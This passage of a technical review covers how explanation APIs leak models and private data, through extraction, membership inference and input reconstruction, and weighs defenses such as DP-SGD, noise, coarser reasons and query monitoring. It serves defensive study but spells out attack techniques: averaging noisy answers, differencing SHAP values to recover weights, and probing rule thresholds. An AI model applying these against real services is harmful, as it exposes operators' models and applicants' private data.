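Reviewing 1,045 flagged accounts at ten minutes each would take about 174 hours. A reviewer can use facts unavailable to a monitor, such as who pays for the account, and can ask the customer what the requests are for. Khilar recommends human review before any enforcement. Knowing some of an attacker's accounts also helps to find the rest. When Khilar gave the monitor 30% of them, it found 96% to 100% of the full set, although this test assumed that the operator knew the size of the campaign and had ideal thresholds.

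Blocking everyone flagged would cut off about 1,000 honest customers to stop 45 probers. If each lost customer costs $100, as in the earlier example of the blocking game, blocking saves money only if the average prober would otherwise do more than about $2,200 of damage. Chen and colleagues suggest waiting a random number of queries before blocking, so that the attacker can't tell which query led to the block. The delay would be risky on an explanation endpoint, where a few more answers may be all the attacker needs.

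Refusing individual queries, as Blacklight does, is milder than closing the customer's account. It worked well against evasion, where the attacker has to keep testing versions of the same image. It would work less well against extraction when few of the inputs resemble each other.

Slowing an account down can also provide evidence. Khilar proposes slowing a suspected group during randomly chosen periods and watching whether its work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this exposed every campaign that shifted its work, but it also flagged 82% to 98% of honest teams whose software automatically switches to another account. An attacker who needs 100 explanations would finish long before the test does, because its 12 weekly periods take almost three months.

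Coarser explanations may be the best response when the service is unsure whether a customer is an attacker, because a wrongly suspected customer still gets predictions and some explanation. None of the detection studies tested this response, so evidence of its value has to come from experiments on how much coarser explanations reveal. It also doesn't protect explanations the service has already released. If the alarm comes at the hundredth request, the attacker can keep training a surrogate on the first 99 explanations.

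## Limiting what the explanation reveals

Withholding explanations is the surest way to stop them from leaking information, but the law often forbids it. Hamdache and colleagues cite US rules on refused credit and EU rules on certain high-risk AI systems, both of which require reasons for some automated decisions.

### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives people who are refused credit a right to specific reasons. Zhong and colleagues quote Rohit Chopra, then director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, who said in 2022 that this right "is not diminished simply because a company uses a complex algorithm". But Regulation B, which implements the act, requires only the principal reasons, and according to its official commentary, listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. A lender can write "length of residence" without explaining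 how or why it counted against the applicant.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people ask for an explanation when a decision seriously affects them and relies on certain high-risk systems, including ones that assess creditworthiness. The explanation covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains most of those duties, so it may apply to lenders sooner.

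An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that, under the General Data Protection Regulation, the customer could demand an intelligible account of how the credit check had used their data to reach its result. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result could be. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

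None of these rules requires a numerical saliency map. A US lender could send the refused applicant in the credit example a letter listing high debt, low income and a missed payment as the reasons. The letter contains no SHAP values, so an attacker who steals it can't divide them by the model's weights to recover the applicant's exact income. The order of the reasons still reveals a ranking, but rankings gave attackers no measurable help in the Cutpurse tests.

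The European ruling is harder to follow safely because telling applicants how different data would have changed the result comes close to giving them a counterfactual, which can reveal a lender's exact threshold. An operator who must give such an answer, or wants to give more than the minimum, needs other ways to limit what the explanation reveals.

### Training with differential privacy

XRand applies differential privacy to a feature ranking. Applied to training, it limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let S be any set of possible models. The training method must satisfy

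P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

where δ is a very small probability, such as 0.00001. The usual method, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), caps how far each record can move the parameters in a training step and then adds random noise.

The definition also limits membership inference. If an attack wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members, it can find at most about e^ε × 0.1% of the members. That limit is 0.27% when ε is 1 and 15% when ε is 5. When ε is 8, the formula gives 298%, so it no longer limits the attack.

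The limit also holds for explanations, as long as the explanation method uses only the finished model and the caller's input. Oksuz and colleagues credit this point to Patel and colleagues. Once training has hidden a record's influence, no later calculation on the model can recover it.

Training with DP-SGD can severely reduce a model's accuracy. Liu and colleagues used it to train an image classifier on CIFAR-100, and attacked the classifier with the help of Grad-CAM maps.

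| ε | Accuracy lost by the model | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | – | 5.0% | 78.3% |
| 200,000 | 11.3 points | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| 1,000 | 28.8 points | 0.1% | 51.1% |
| 100 | 34.7 points | 0.1% | 50.6% |

The formal guarantee offers no meaningful protection at any of the three settings, yet the attack almost stopped working. The noise probably kept the model from memorizing its training images, but it also severely limited what else the model learned. Even at the weakest setting, the Grad-CAM maps were no more informative than the output of an edge detector that ignores the model.

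*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller loss of accuracy with DP-SGD. Accuracy fell by 8% on CIFAR-100 with an ε of 10, and by 2.5% on a set of German traffic signs with an ε of 9. The CIFAR-100 test used a different network, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. An operator would have to measure the loss on its own model.

DP-SGD protects only the people in the training data, so it doesn't protect an applicant outside that data whose explanation leaks private information. It also doesn't stop anyone from copying the model.

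### Counterfactuals from a privately trained model

The privacy guarantee can fail when the explanation method itself uses the training data. The counterfactual method NICE, for example, starts its search from real training records. In *Explanations Leak*, Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) attacked privately trained networks that returned NICE counterfactuals. The table shows their results, in percent, for a model that predicts from brainwave readings whether a person's eyes are open.

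| Training | Model accuracy | Attack accuracy, no counterfactuals | Attack accuracy, with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96 | 58 | 77 |
| ε = 10 | 90 | 57 | 68 |
| ε = 5 | 88 | 38 | 74 |
| ε = 3 | 87 | 27 | 79 |
| ε = 1 | 82 | 26 | 43 |

Ezzeddine and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals undo much of the protection. On a second dataset, used for locating people indoors from Wi-Fi signals, counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 44% to 70% when ε was 3.

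These figures are a poor measure of what counterfactuals add. An attack that is right 26% of the time on a yes-or-no question is still a threat, because reversing every answer would make it right 74% of the time. The figures may be low only because the attack rarely called anyone a member.

The share of members found equals the accuracy in these results, and precision stayed between 67% and 69%. At an ε of 3, the attack with counterfactuals therefore found 79 of every 100 members, compared with 27 without them, but its false alarms rose in proportion, from about 13 to 37. The study gives no results at a fixed false-positive rate, which would show whether the attack had become better at telling members from non-members.

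Ezzeddine and colleagues also tried training on fewer records. With active learning, the operator trains on a small random sample, adds the records the model is least certain about, and repeats. The Wi-Fi model needed 10% of the available records to match the accuracy it reached when trained on all of them. The brainwave model needed 77%, and attacks with counterfactuals still reached 72% accuracy against it.

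Operators have a good reason to train on fewer records, since a record they never use can't leak through the model. But training on fewer records can also make a defense look better than it is. If a model trains on 10% of the records and an attacker identifies all of them, the study's overall measure still counts the other 90% as "defended". The records chosen for training may also be the most vulnerable, since unusual records are both hard to classify and easy to expose.

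### Protecting the reference records

Explanation methods sometimes use private records that the model was not trained on. The SHAP values in the credit example revealed the average income, debt and missed payments of the lender's past customers. Patel and colleagues designed private local explanations to protect such records.

For the credit model, the lender can protect past customers simply by adding random noise to the average income used in its explanations. Suppose it caps incomes at $200,000 and averages those of 10,000 past customers. Replacing one customer can change the average by at most $20, so adding noise with an average size of $20, drawn from a Laplace distribution, gives differential privacy with an ε of 1. The published average might be $60,013 instead of $60,000, a difference applicants would never notice. The lender adds the noise once and uses the same noisy average in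 every explanation, so further requests reveal nothing more about past customers.

LIME-style explanations are harder to protect if the system fits a new local model to private records for every request, because each answer reveals a little more about those records. By the simplest accounting, 100 answers with an ε of 0.1 each add up to an ε of 10. According to Ben Hmida and colleagues, Patel's team uses an adaptive form of DP-SGD that adds as little to this total as an accurate explanation allows.

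Making the reference data private does not hide the model's weights or information about the applicant. In the credit example, an attacker could still work out the weights by subtracting one set of SHAP values from another, because the noisy average cancels out.

### Clipping, masking and noise

DeepLeak changes the explanation itself, so the operator doesn't have to retrain the model. For methods without settings of their own, such as plain gradients, it works in three steps:

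- **Clipping** limits extreme values.
- **Masking** sets weak values to zero.
- **Noise** adds a random amount to every value.

If a map has the values 0.9, 0.3 and 0.02, clipping at 0.5 changes them to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.02. Masking everything below 0.05 then gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0, and adding noise might turn these into 0.47, 0.34 and 0.02.

The printed algorithm masks every value below the threshold, including all negative ones. It would mask the refused applicant's entire explanation, because the SHAP values are −0.4, −0.5 and −0.4. An operator should compare absolute values with the threshold instead.

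DeepLeak searches for safer settings for explanation methods that can be configured. SHAP and LIME leak less when they divide an image into fewer segments. Occlusion, which hides part of the image to see how the prediction changes, leaks less when it hides larger blocks. Both changes make the explanation coarser.

Ben Hmida and colleagues tested 15 explanation methods on three image datasets. They report 46.5% to 95% less membership leakage, with an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3%. The table shows some individual results as the percentage of members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate. The Anchors method lists conditions that are sufficient to keep the prediction the same.

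| Explanation and dataset | Default settings | DeepLeak | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, CIFAR-10 | 10.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| SHAP, traffic signs | 28.8 | 0.3 | 8.2 |
| LIME, traffic signs | 21.5 | 0.1 | 18.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, traffic signs | 43.5 | 15.9 | 0.4 |
| Anchors, CIFAR-100 | 43.3 | 20.0 | 62.3 |

DeepLeak lowered leakage in every test, but some of the remaining leakage was serious. An attack that finds 20% of members with so few false alarms is far stronger than most attacks described earlier.

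The attacker in these tests had unusual advantages. The attacker trained an imitation model on part of the target's training data, and Ben Hmida and colleagues reported the best of 20 runs. When the attacker had only separate data, the share of CIFAR-10 members found through LIME fell from 10.3% to 4.6%, but the share found through VarGrad, a relative of SmoothGrad, rose from 6.8% to 9.0%. The attacker also learned from non-members that came from a different source than the members. If the final tests also took non-members from a different source, part of the measured leakage may come from recognizing unfamiliar images.

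It is also unclear how well the defense would work against an attacker who prepares for it. The published algorithm runs the attack on the altered explanations but has no step that retrains the attack on them. An attack trained on clean maps could fail on noisy ones simply because they look different. Ben Hmida and colleagues describe the defense as empirical and offer no formal guarantee.

The 3.3% figure needs even more caution because Ben Hmida and colleagues measured usefulness by how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. By that measure, an explanation that is always blank would be perfect. They also tried measuring how well the explanation matches the model's behavior, but dropped that measure because its values varied too widely between methods. The tests therefore show that the altered explanations are stable, but don't show whether they still give the right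 reasons.

### Two defenses that left the attack working

MemGuard, an older defense, adds noise to a model's confidence scores to mislead attacks that use them to infer membership in the training data, but it leaves explanations unchanged. When Liu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100 with four explanation methods, their attack still reached an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the attack found 2.3% to 2.6% of members, compared with 4.3% to 5.2% without the defense.

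Liu and colleagues say the attack survived MemGuard because the maps were unprotected. But against an undefended model, the attack was almost as strong without maps. They didn't test the attack without maps against MemGuard, so we can't tell how much the maps helped it survive. An operator who protects one output should still test attacks that combine it with the others.

The second failure was a defense against model extraction. Yan and colleagues, whose work Oksuz and colleagues review, copied image classifiers by training a surrogate to match both their predictions and their explanations. They also tested a defense that slightly shifted the explanation's values using the fast gradient sign method, a standard way to create adversarial examples. The defense changed the surrogate's accuracy by only 0.49 percentage points on SVHN and 0.65 on CIFAR-10.

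The perturbation may have left the useful information in the explanations intact. Or the surrogate may have learned mostly from the predictions, in which case removing the explanations would hardly have mattered either. To tell which, an operator needs to compare the protected service with one that gives no explanations.

### Noise trained against image recovery

Random noise doesn't target the parts of a saliency map that help an attacker most. In *Learning to Generate Inversion-Resistant Model Explanations*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues train a network to find those parts. Their system, GNIME, uses two networks. One learns to reconstruct the user's photograph from the explanation. The other learns to add noise that makes the reconstruction fail, with a penalty for changing the explanation too much. The two train in turns, so the noise has to work against a reconstruction network that keeps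 adapting to it. The operator then deploys only the noise network.

Jeong and colleagues tested GNIME with plain gradients, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation. In their best result on face recognition, it cut by 84.8% the rate at which a separate classifier could identify the person in the reconstructed image. They also report that the noise was too small to notice and that the explanations kept their meaning.

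An attacker can also adapt to GNIME by sending their own photographs to the protected service, collecting the altered maps and training a new network to reconstruct the photographs from them. GNIME's alternating training is designed to counter this, but it can't cover every network an attacker might build.

Protecting the map also has a limited effect because an attacker can still use the predictions. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, maps multiplied the attacker's success against a service that identified celebrities by 2.4. However well the operator disguised the maps, an attacker who ignored them would still have about 42% of the success possible with undisguised maps.

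### Private counterfactuals against copying

Some operators generate counterfactuals with a neural network, which they can train with DP-SGD. Ezzeddine, Akel and colleagues (2025), in *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance*, tested whether this training makes a model harder to copy. Their attacker, who knew neither the training data nor the model's design, sent up to 1,000 random records and trained a surrogate on the answers.

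One target predicted whether house prices in an area were above or below the median. The table shows the results as the researchers added more noise while training the generator. Agreement is the surrogate's fidelity after 1,000 queries. Prediction gain is how much the counterfactual raises the probability of the desired class.

| Noise in the generator | Agreement | Prediction gain |
|---|---|---|
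| None | 80% | 0.488 |
| 0.9 | 72% | 0.055 |

Guessing between two classes of equal size gives 50% agreement, so the noise removed about a quarter of the attacker's advantage over guessing. It also removed almost nine-tenths of the counterfactuals' usefulness. The refused applicant in the credit example had a 0.35 probability of approval. Advice that raised it by 0.055 would bring it to about 0.41, and the lender would refuse again.

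Adding noise to the classifier's own training also lowered agreement. With noise of 0.1 in the classifier, agreement peaked at 76%, and adding noise to the generator as well lowered the peak to 70%. But noise in the classifier also harms its predictions. On the brainwave data, noise of 0.9 reduced accuracy from 94% to 85%.

This poor trade-off isn't surprising, because differential privacy hides individual training records, while an attacker copying the model wants its decision boundary, which depends on all the records together. A counterfactual has to cross that boundary to be useful. In this experiment, noise hindered copying mainly by making the counterfactuals' advice wrong.

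### True reasons that reveal less

Zhong and colleagues limit leakage without adding noise. Their method, Faithful Defense, is for lenders who explain a refusal by quoting the rule behind it. The lender adds other facts about the applicant to the rule, so the explanation applies to fewer people.

Suppose a lender refuses everyone with an income below 42, and 40 of 100 past customers earned less than that. When the lender explains its refusal of a 24-year-old renter, it can reveal less by adding the applicant's age or tenancy to the income condition. If 12 of the 40 were under 25 and 20 rented, adding age reveals less than adding tenancy. The explanation becomes "income below 42 and age under 25". Everyone who fits this description would be refused, but a competitor who reads it learns the decision for only 12 of the past customers instead of 40.

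In general, the method chooses additional conditions to minimize

number of past customers who fit the rule and all the added conditions

with a limit on how many conditions it may add. Finding the best set is a hard problem, but a greedy method that always adds the condition excluding the most remaining customers achieves at least 63% of the best possible exclusion. It usually took less than a tenth of a second in tests.

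Zhong and colleagues tried three attack strategies with up to 2,000 queries on three credit datasets. On two of them, surrogates trained on these explanations usually made more errors than surrogates trained on the bare rules. In some tests, the attacker did no better than without explanations. The difference was smaller on the third dataset, which covered loan approvals.

The method protects small models poorly. With the single-rule lender, the attacker can send the same application with an age of 40, see that the lender still refuses, and conclude that age isn't the reason. If the attacker then sends an income of 42, the lender approves the application, which confirms the threshold. The attacker could also compare two explanations. If another applicant is told "income below 42 and renting", the condition that appears in both explanations is probably the real rule.

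The added condition can mislead honest applicants in the same way. The 24-year-old may wait a year, apply again and be refused again. The condition may also be unlawful in the United States, because the commentary to Regulation B says the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered. Zhong and colleagues argue that the lender could split its rule into one for people under 25 and one for everyone else, without changing any decision, and then quote the first. A regulator might not accept this, particularly with a characteristic as sensitive as age.

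### Averaging away the noise

Noise protects an explanation only if the attacker can't remove it. As in the blocking game, an attacker can average away noise that the operator draws anew for each answer. Suppose the attacker averages k answers to the same request, each with noise that has a standard deviation of σ. The variances of independent errors add up, so the sum of k answers has a variance of kσ², and dividing the sum by k gives

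standard deviation of the average = √(kσ²) / k = σ/√k

Averaging 100 answers cuts the noise to a tenth. Suppose the lender adds noise of 0.05 to an income gradient of 0.04. A single answer might be −0.01 or 0.09, which is almost useless. The average of 100 answers is typically within 0.005 of the true value, and the average of 10,000 is typically within 0.0005.

The operator can give repeated requests the same noise by storing its first answer or by computing the noise from the input and a secret key. Faithful Defense goes further and reuses an old explanation whenever one fits a new applicant, so similar applicants don't each reveal a different set of conditions.

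Returning the same answer doesn't help against an attacker who varies the request. They could ask about incomes of 50.00, 50.01 and 50.02, each of which brings new noise. Rounding the inputs before looking up the stored answer would stop that trick, but not the next one. In the credit model, the SHAP value for income rises by 0.04 for each additional $1,000. If every SHAP value has noise of 0.05, an attacker who compares incomes of 50 and 150 gets the weight as

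(difference between the two SHAP values) / 100

with a typical error of √2 × 0.05 / 100, or about 0.0007. Two requests are enough to find the weight to within about 2%. Rounding the SHAP values to one decimal place fails in the same way, since it shifts the estimate by at most 0.001. More complicated models are better protected because their slopes change from place to place, but a surrogate trained on many noisy explanations will still average out some of the noise.

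Retraining the model also weakens the protection that noise provides. If the operator keeps the old noise, an attacker can subtract the old answer from the new one and learn exactly how the explanation changed. If the operator draws new noise, the attacker gets another sample to average. Neither choice protects the first answer, which may already be enough for a membership test that needs only one request.

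### Looking after stored reports

After an operator sends an explanation to a customer, the copy in the operator's own files can still leak. Oksuz and colleagues recommend treating these reports as sensitive data by encrypting them, limiting how long they are stored, logging who reads them, and restricting access to people who need it. An operator might overlook these ordinary precautions for a table of SHAP values, which doesn't look like personal data but can reveal an applicant's income.

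Deleting explanation reports limits how much a thief can take. A service that explains 1,000 decisions a day and keeps the reports for two years holds 730,000 of them. If it deletes them after 30 days, it holds 30,000. A US lender can't delete everything that soon, because Regulation B requires it to keep the statement of reasons for a consumer loan for 25 months. But that statement can be a short letter, and the lender can delete the precise attributions after writing it.

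Access rules don't help when customers post their own explanations online or forward them to someone else. The operator can reduce that risk only by putting less into each explanation. Access rules also don't stop attackers who request explanations as ordinary customers, so the operator still needs to monitor queries.

### Which measure works against which attack

The table compares the measures for the three attacks these studies address. "Untested" means the studies described here did not measure the effect. None of the studies tested whether its defense makes evasion harder, and XRand is the only defense designed against backdoors.

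| Measure | Copying the model | Membership inference | Recovering a user's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasons in words | Withholds exact values, but a stated threshold still leaks | Withholds exact values; untested | Withholds the numbers the attacker needs |
| DP-SGD for the model | Not designed for this | Strong guarantee if ε is small, often at a high cost in accuracy | No protection |
| Private reference data | Leaves the weights exposed | Protects the reference records only | No protection |
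| Clipping, masking and noise | Untested | Large reductions in tests, no guarantee | Untested |
| MemGuard | Not designed for this | Leaves attacks with repeated queries working | No protection |
| GNIME | Untested | Untested | Large reductions for faces, but predictions still leak |
| Private counterfactuals | Small reduction, with much worse advice | Untested | Untested |
| True rules with added conditions | Slows copying, less so for simple models | Not designed for this | Untested |
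| Returning the stored answer | Stops averaging of identical requests only | Doesn't stop attacks that need one request | Doesn't protect the first answer |
| Access limits and deletion | No effect on ordinary callers | No effect on ordinary callers | Fewer reports to steal, but customers can still share theirs |
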